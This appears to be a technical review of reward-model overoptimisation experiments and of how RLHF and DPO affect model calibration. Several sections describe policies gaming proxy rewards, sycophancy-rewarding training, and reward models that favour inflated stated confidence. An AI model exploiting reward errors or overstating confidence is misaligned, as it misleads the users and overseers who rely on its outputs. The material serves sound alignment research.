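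Matching the raters is not always desirable. Much of the disagreement between raters in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments is probably noise, and amplifying a noisy majority can be a sensible way to reduce it. They found that a middle setting worked best, since lower settings produced too little variety and quality declined at higher ones.

To measure the effect on calibration, they started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained to follow instructions. They trained some copies with DPO and others with the DPO form of their method at several values of α. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and took the probabilities of the options A to D as the model's confidence. DPO made calibration clearly worse than in the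 starting model. As α increased, calibration error fell, soon dropping below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed similar to DPO's.

The comparison supports the derivation, because the models differ in the entropy weight and the calibration error moves in the predicted direction. It is less clear whether Soft Preference Learning counts as a repair. At the exact optimum, it gives the same policy as raising the RLHF policy's probabilities for whole answers to the power β/α and rescaling them to sum to one. For a multiple-choice answer that is a single letter, this is ordinary temperature scaling, which a developer can apply after training without changing the model. It lowers excessive confidence but never changes which option the model ranks first, and with two options it also preserves the order of confidence across questions. The trained models departed slightly from this, since values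 of α just above β gave somewhat higher accuracy than DPO, which rescaling could not have done. The method has a clearer advantage in longer text, where raising the temperature token by token soon produces nonsense and Soft Preference Learning mostly does not.

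## Experiments with a known reward

The proofs don't establish how much quality a policy loses in practice, because the true value of an answer to an open-ended prompt is unknown. Researchers therefore simulate the raters, using a large reward model to judge which answers are better and treating its scores as the true values. They can compute this gold reward for thousands of answers at every stage of training, which would be very expensive with human raters.

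### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built the design that later studies adapted. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. They sampled pairs of answers from an initial policy, marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and collected 100,000 such comparisons, holding out 10%. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model because real human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

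The researchers next optimised a policy against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and most of these runs had no KL penalty. The gold model scored the results but did not influence the optimisation. All scores are measured relative to the initial policy's average, which is set to zero.

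One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are irregular, so the main results are averages over many prompts.

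### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that average gold reward R follows

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the data, with different values for each method and proxy. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.

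With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the best-of-n curve is d − 0.25d². Gold reward rises to 1 at d = 2, falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and returns to zero, the initial policy's level, at d = 4. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 147 answers per prompt and the return to zero at about 24 million.

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d once d is large, so a developer who could see only that score would have no sign of the peak. The experiment therefore supports the simplest form of the critique's first claim, for a reward model that nobody updates.

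The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The reinforcement-learning curve has a known defect at the start of training, where d = 0 and its slope is infinite.

The two curves can't be compared at the same d, because reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence for a given improvement. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

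The fall in gold reward also rules out purely independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy, because the proofs showed that gold reward would keep rising with such errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where features that indicated quality in that data no longer do. In their example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but padding them further eventually stops helping.

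### Larger proxies, more data and a KL penalty

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the gold reward peaked higher and declined more gently with larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as proxies grew. The researchers could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size.

More data also helped, but the effect was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size, and all of them improved above that threshold. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 distinct comparisons helped substantially. The coefficients did not follow a clean trend as data increased, and a later study examined this relationship further.

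Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the larger one did not overoptimize more. It started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only these two sizes.

The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. It did allow a higher proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Still, it fits the concern that the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point and not on how accurate the reward is.

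### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this prevents overoptimisation. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

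For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO's objective targets a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO's always favours a wider one, which may be why IPO declined less.

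The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate more firmly than they support either formula.

A policy trained this way still has an implicit reward, which can be found by solving the formula for π* for r. Apart from a constant for each prompt, this reward is the weight of the KL penalty times log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Rafailov and colleagues measured how often it ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one and compared this accuracy with the win rate. The two had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They were weakly correlated for IPO, but entirely because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss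 was no better at predicting the win rate. A developer watching the usual figures during training would therefore not have seen the decline.

Wordiness alone did not explain the decline. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

### How far a given amount of data can be trusted

A developer might accept a limit on optimisation and ask where to set it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons, M. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, no policy that learns from the comparisons can improve on the reference policy by more than

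σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

One term in the minimum comes from the number of comparisons and the other from the KL limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those compared, and the largest of m independent normal values grows only like √(2 log m). The KL limit has a similar effect, since a policy limited to a divergence of K can be about as selective as one that picks the best of e^K answers.

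With p = 1, the most generous case, 600 comparisons support an improvement of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 support at most 5.2. Allowing a KL divergence above about 7.1 in the first case, or 13.3 in the second, cannot raise these bounds and can only give the policy more room to exploit errors. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also show that, for suitably chosen comparisons, a policy can come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy labels.

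Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each of up to 1,000 prompts. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

| Curve fitted to the peak gold reward, smallest proxy | Share of variance explained (R²) |
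|---|---|
| a + b√(log M) | 0.992 |
| a + b log M | 0.990 |
| a + b√M | 0.803 |
| a + bM | 0.571 |

Each fit is based on ten proxies. Logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than the faster alternatives, but for the smallest proxy the results don't show whether √(log M) or log M fits better. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the R² for √(log M) fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

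A limit of this kind is a crude form of second-order information, because it uses the amount of data to bound how far the score should be optimised. It doesn't identify which answers the proxy scores wrongly, and it is hard to set exactly because p is unknown. Finding the peaks in the experiment also required checking the gold reward at every n, which a developer with only a proxy cannot do. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected existing answers rather than training a policy, and they list policy training and human preferences as future work.

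### Refitting the reward on fresh answers

Refitting the reward to new comparisons of the policy's latest answers still uses first-order feedback, because the new labels record only which answers are better. If refitting removed the drift, the critique's case for a second signal would be much weaker.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts. Split the total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round that is as good as the first was at the start. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

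R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain from refitting is βd log k. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round has lost all its improvement by d = 7.4. Over the same distance, a second round would add 2.6 points of gold reward, a third 1.5 and a fourth 1.1. Refitting also moves the peak k times further out but does not remove it. The formula can't hold for unlimited k, and it assumes that each round starts as cleanly as the first.

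In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million, and proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected gold labels for pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy, and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps with a small KL penalty. They tested the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

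In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided that each round's policy started from the initial model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and slight over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design tested.

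Part of the benefit came from having more data. The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons so far, which gave the last one four times as many as the first. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, so it also mattered which answers the labels covered. The method's gains may look large partly because the first proxy was weak, since it was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. Proxies in the earlier OpenAI experiment needed more than that to beat chance, though the two setups differ too much for a direct comparison.

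Refitting did little to improve a policy that had already deteriorated. When the researchers continued training the previous round's policy instead of starting again, average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the previous policy's parameters with those of its starting point worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. These two methods come closest to the formula's assumption that distance adds up across rounds, and their results show that the prediction depends heavily on stopping each round before the policy deteriorates.

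Average scores can hide disagreement about the best answers, so Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the mismatch shrank at first and then grew again at high KL divergence, with the fastest growth in the first round. This measure can miss errors, because two reward models could have the same distribution of scores but score individual answers differently. But a growing mismatch is clear evidence that the proxy is becoming unreliable again.

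Refitting removed most of the visible damage, which is evidence against the strong claim that first-order feedback cannot keep a reward usable. However, it did not stop the drift within a round, and the proxy's scores gave no indication of when to refit next. Repeated refitting is also not, in general, guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that would guarantee convergence if small changes in the reward led to small changes in the policy's answers, but they note that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition.

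### Fresh answers with a fixed judge

Fresh answers are not enough if the reward model judging them never changes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that are language models and write out which of two answers is better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, ranked by readers' votes, and used it as the gold reward. They then used its labels to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. Each judge supervised a policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

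The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, but the verdict-only judges trained policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Five of those eight gaps were clearly above zero when the researchers resampled the match results, though this analysis does not account for variation between training runs. Similarly, a 4-billion-parameter judge produced a better policy when its training was stopped at 250 steps, with 79.2% accuracy, than at 300 steps, with 82.3% accuracy.

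This drift appeared in a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size. The policy's gold rating reached 803 at step 320 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, while the rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two judges' ratings use separate scales, so only the directions are comparable. The gold scale works like chess ratings, and this drop means the gold model would rate the earlier policy's story higher about 85% of the time.

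Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. In a fit to 16 configurations, each doubling of a verdict-only judge's size was associated with 136 more rating points, and each doubling of the policy's size with 176. For reasoning judges, the figures were 116 for the judge and 119 for the policy. The fit explains 95% of the variance, but it uses six coefficients for 16 data points, and Raychev and colleagues did not test it on new configurations.

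Their comparison of judges has two confounds. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by supervised learning, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference in results. The gold model also gives verdicts without reasoning, and might share preferences with the judges that work the same way. The finding that a static accuracy test can pick the wrong judge is consistent with the DPO results, but the ranking of the two kinds of judge is much less certain.

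### What the gold model cannot show about people

All these gold rewards are learned models, so the experiments measure how well a proxy tracks another model. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The design can capture over-optimisation that comes from a mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not from a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

For the riddle about holes and water, the proxy model scored an answer about a pothole highest out of 30,000. The gold model gave that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. The experiment counts this as an improvement, though most people would call the pothole answer wrong.

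Simulated labels are also unusually clean. In most of these studies, the gold model always chose the answer with the higher score. Aouad and colleagues added random errors, but those average out as data accumulates. A mistake that many raters share, such as assuming that nothing failed because the log recorded no failure, would recur in every refit. Wang and colleagues suggest that policies and evaluators trained in turn may develop shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. The refitting experiment offers little evidence on this because its labels had no blind spots by definition.

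A proxy and a gold model with similar training may make the same mistakes, which would hide over-optimisation. The gold model may also become unreliable on strange answers, so that part of a measured decline is its own error. The Reddit gold model matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but those were human-written stories, not the output of an optimised policy. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated verdict-only policy began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the verdict-only policy's story 42 times, too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking, and no human readers took part.

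## Confidence before and after preference training

To see what preference training does to a model's confidence, researchers compare the model with its own earlier stage.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made this comparison well known with two calibration plots, one for the pretrained model and one for the model after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. A calibration plot groups answers by the probability the model gave them and shows the share correct in each group, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. GPT-4's points lay close to the diagonal before post-training and moved away from it afterwards. Later work often cites these plots as the first sign of the problem, but the plots cover only one model and don't separate the effect of RLHF from the rest of post-training.

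The final model was still fairly well calibrated on some questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Similarly confident answers from GPT-3.5 were right only 55% of the time. This comparison is between two different models, so it can't show how post-training affected either one.

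### Why pretraining should give calibrated answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, try to explain why a pretrained model would be calibrated. They measure confidence in the meaning of an answer, not in its exact wording. They sample 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model has 70% confidence in that answer.

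Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y|x) over the texts the model learns from. This is a proper scoring rule, so miscalibration costs something. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident, and that each question has only two possible meanings. Its average loss on these questions is

−0.6 · log 0.7 − 0.4 · log 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. The model could do this by multiplying the probability of every wording of its favoured answer by e^(−0.44) and rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1.

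Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of the following kind lowers its loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of the favoured answer's wordings by e^(τ(c)), where c is the model's confidence and τ is any function with values between −1 and 1.

The theorem does not show that training finds these adjustments. The researchers assume that pretraining picks up any improvement that is easy to learn. They argue that these adjustments are easy to learn when the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. They have only partial proofs for these two claims.

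Preference training puts no comparable pressure on confidence. At the exact optimum, it raises the raters' preference shares to the power 1/β, a transformation unrelated to how often an answer is correct. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, but doesn't rule it out.

In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The most informative comparison tested Mistral-7B after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and after both SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this pattern because SFT, like pretraining, uses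 the cross-entropy loss. The comparison covers only one base model, but it separates the effects of preference training from those of SFT, which most before-and-after comparisons do not.

Miscalibration also has causes other than preference training. Pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but it often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. The theory predicts some miscalibration here, because a model can't determine what it will answer before it has worked through the problem.

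### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared the stated confidence of two open models before and after preference training. One was trained with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Each version answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The models used a range of scores before preference training but mostly the top of the scale afterwards.

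To find out why, the researchers tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), along with a prompt explaining the scale. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had the high score and the better one the low score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

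The added scores were random, so they contained no information about quality. A policy trained on such a reward can therefore score higher by claiming more confidence, without improving its answers. However, the bias may depend on how the confidence is expressed. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that an open reward model scored plain statements highest (4.0), followed by statements with added certainty (0.8) and hedged statements (−1.9).

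Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M changes the reward model. It takes the answer that raters chose, y_c, and the one they rejected, y_r, adds high and low confidence scores to each, and fine-tunes the reward model to minimise

−E[ log σ(r(y_c, high) − r(y_c, low)) + log σ(r(y_r, low) − r(y_r, high)) ].

The reward model thus learns to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Ordinary PPO follows.

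PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, scores what remains as r̂, and compares this with a running average of recent scores, r̄. The reward is then

r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the policy claims 90% confidence and 1.2 if it claims 10%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with the 90% claim and 0.8 with the 10% claim.

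Both methods add a training signal for the model's confidence in its answer, and neither requires the correct answer. However, they use preference as a proxy for correctness, so a misconception that raters like would earn a bonus for high confidence. PPO-C's formula is also not a proper scoring rule. For a given answer, the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a policy that fully optimised it would state 100% when the expected score is above average and 0% when it is below, never an intermediate value such as 70%.

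### What the two corrections changed

The researchers applied each method to SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested the resulting models on six question sets, both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. They used calibration error to measure calibration and AUROC to measure sensitivity. The table gives Llama3-8B's results for direct answers on two of the sets. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

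| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 41% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 47% | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 47% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B don't support their conclusion that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. PPO lowered the calibration error in 9 of the 12 combinations of question set and prompting style. AUROC rose in six of them and fell in six. With direct answers from Mistral-7B, PPO raised the calibration error on five of the six question sets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

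Llama3-8B's calibration improved largely because its accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to calibration error gives an estimate of average confidence. By that estimate, PPO raised stated confidence in all 12 combinations, but accuracy usually rose by more. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and estimated confidence from 98.5% to 99.6%, so the model became better calibrated even though it was more confident.

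A control run gives stronger evidence of damage. The prompts in ordinary PPO never asked for a confidence score, so the biased reward had little chance to affect stated confidence. In the control run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the reward model was still uncorrected. Compared with ordinary PPO, Llama3-8B's calibration error was higher in 9 of the 12 combinations and its AUROC was lower in 9. On a set of science exam questions with direct answers, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50, which is chance. In three combinations, accuracy and calibration error add up to exactly 1 and AUROC is exactly 0.5, as they would if the model claimed full confidence in every answer. The effect was much weaker in Mistral-7B.

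The control run is also the fairest baseline for the corrections, because PPO-M differs from it only in the reward model. For Llama3-8B, PPO-C had lower calibration error than the control in all 12 combinations and higher AUROC in 10. Compared with the SFT model that training started from, PPO-C's AUROC was higher in six combinations and lower in six. PPO-C therefore prevented most of the loss, but it didn't make confidence more informative than it was before RLHF. The SFT model's confidence was also not very informative to begin with, since its AUROC never exceeded 0.65.

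General usefulness changed little. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

The chat format could cause some of the apparent effect of training. Researchers usually test a pretrained model on plain text and an instruction-tuned one inside a chat template, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the effects of training and the chat format separately on six pairs of open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

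On MMLU, the average calibration error of the answer probabilities was 0.06 for the pretrained models, 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models without the template, and 0.22 with it. Post-training therefore accounts for most of the increase and the template for a small part. The error rose in all six pairs, from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, even though accuracy also rose. The two models in each pair differ in everything that happened after pretraining, so the study can't isolate how much of the increase came from preference training. The Mistral lineage suggests that the preference step was responsible, but it is only one case.

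The researchers then placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message. The gap was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of replying "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it used a verbal scale. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. The models had not chosen most of these answers themselves, because the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's message in turn.

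Only one of the four options can be correct, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sycophancy would have produced more confidence in the user's answers than in the assistant's.

Presenting a model's answer as the user's lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 without any retraining. This may be more than a change of scale, because the models gave some wrong answers up to 60% confidence when the answers were presented as their own, but almost none when they were presented as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report calibration error and Brier scores but not AUROC, so it's unclear how much the change of speaker improves sensitivity. The comparison includes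 only instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't show that preference training created the bias.

### A deliberately bad reward with little effect

If rewarding a model for pleasing the user damages its calibration, an extreme version of that reward should damage it badly. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 extra for confident language. For comparison, Sahoo used ordinary fine-tuning to train another copy on correct answers to trivia questions.

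Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after neutral fine-tuning and 0.103 after sycophantic training. The difference between the original and sycophantic models was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Sahoo acknowledges this and describes the effect as "directional".

The result is evidence against the idea that any reward for agreement or confidence quickly ruins calibration, but it doesn't show that such rewards are harmless. The 95% interval for the sycophantic model's error runs from 0.082 to 0.135, so a moderate increase is possible. Training was short, at 750 steps, and the model's initial behavior worked against it, since the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training began. The reward was for agreement and confident wording, whereas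 the test measured the probabilities of the letters A to D when no user was pushing a wrong answer.

Sahoo also argues that sycophantic training left miscalibration that later correction could not remove. After correction, the calibration error was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the neutrally fine-tuned model, and 0.060 for the original model, which had received neither kind of training. The gap of 0.005 between the two fine-tuned models, measured on 800 questions, is weak support for the claim, especially since the original model had a higher error than both.

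### Recovering calibration afterwards

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that an RLHF policy built by Anthropic looked miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 made it fairly well calibrated on several tests. With two options, that temperature lowers 98.3% confidence to about 84%. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that temperature scaling could not fix.

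A developer usually needs questions with known answers to choose the temperature. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretrained model's confidence instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method lowered the calibration error from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 1.5% for a temperature fitted to known answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the error from 16.7% to 2.4%, close to the 2.3% achieved with known answers.

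Luo and colleagues also looked at where in the network the overconfidence arises by converting the state after each layer of Llama 3.1 8B into probabilities for the answer options. When the pretrained and post-trained versions chose the same answer, their intermediate predictions were similar, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. When the two versions chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at one intermediate layer. The researchers call the first pattern "confidence drift" and the second "process drift". Their method still produces a single temperature, so it can make the model less confident in a changed answer but can't restore the original one.

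Asking a model to state its confidence is another option, and often the only one when a developer doesn't publish token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five models trained with RLHF on trivia, science and common misconceptions. To estimate a model's answer probabilities, they sampled ten answers and counted how often the most common one appeared. They compared this figure with the model's stated confidence, which they sometimes requested after asking it to list several possible answers.

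Listing four possible answers lowered the calibration error of the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT from 0.14 to 0.05 on trivia, from 0.26 to 0.07 on science and from 0.45 to 0.20 on misconceptions. Llama-2-70B-Chat also improved on all three. Claude 1 improved less consistently, and when it gave a single answer, its stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled answers on two of the three sets.

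This is compatible with the finding that RLHF inflates stated confidence, because stated confidence can rise during preference training and still be better calibrated than the model's answer probabilities. That advantage may not carry over to other models and tests. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their instruction-tuned models for percentages in the chat format, calibration errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Their test was harder because the models had to give a percentage for every option, not just the one they preferred.

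Rescaling the probabilities doesn't change how a model words its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models still used confident wording more often than hedged wording at the maximum temperature setting.

A developer can also retrain the model. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Their main method uses only the ordinary loss −log π(y|x) on the correct letter. The table shows calibration errors on new questions from the same sources as the training data and on a separate science exam.

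| Model | After preference training (same sources / new exam) | With temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on the original sources for all four models. On the new exam, it did clearly better for two models and about the same or slightly worse for the others. Accuracy rose by one to four points on the original sources, and GPT-4 did not consistently prefer responses from either before or after fine-tuning. Calibration returned once training again used a proper loss, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' account of pretraining.

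Xiao and colleagues chose these four models for their notably poor calibration. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was already reasonably well calibrated in their tests. Their results show that poor calibration after preference training can be repaired in these models. They don't establish how common the problem is, although the paper describes it as universal.

Training a model on its calibration error alone reduced that error almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options.

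### Lost information or a change of scale

When a model gives a single confidence score for each answer, temperature scaling can repair calibration but not sensitivity. It raises the odds to the power 1/T, which keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature can slightly change how they rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives 60% and 40% to the two options on one question, and on another gives 62% to one option and splits the rest equally among three others. A temperature of 2 lowers the first confidence to 55% and the second to 42%, reversing their order. The model's preferred option on each question stays the same.

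Corrections more flexible than temperature scaling can change which option scores highest. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes matrix scaling, which replaces the list of option scores z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants, both fitted to data. Temperature scaling is the special case where W multiplies every score by the same number and b is zero. Sahoo used a version of matrix scaling that raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points and lowered the calibration error. Fitting it requires known answers, so some of the gain may come from new information in those answers rather than from information that training had hidden.

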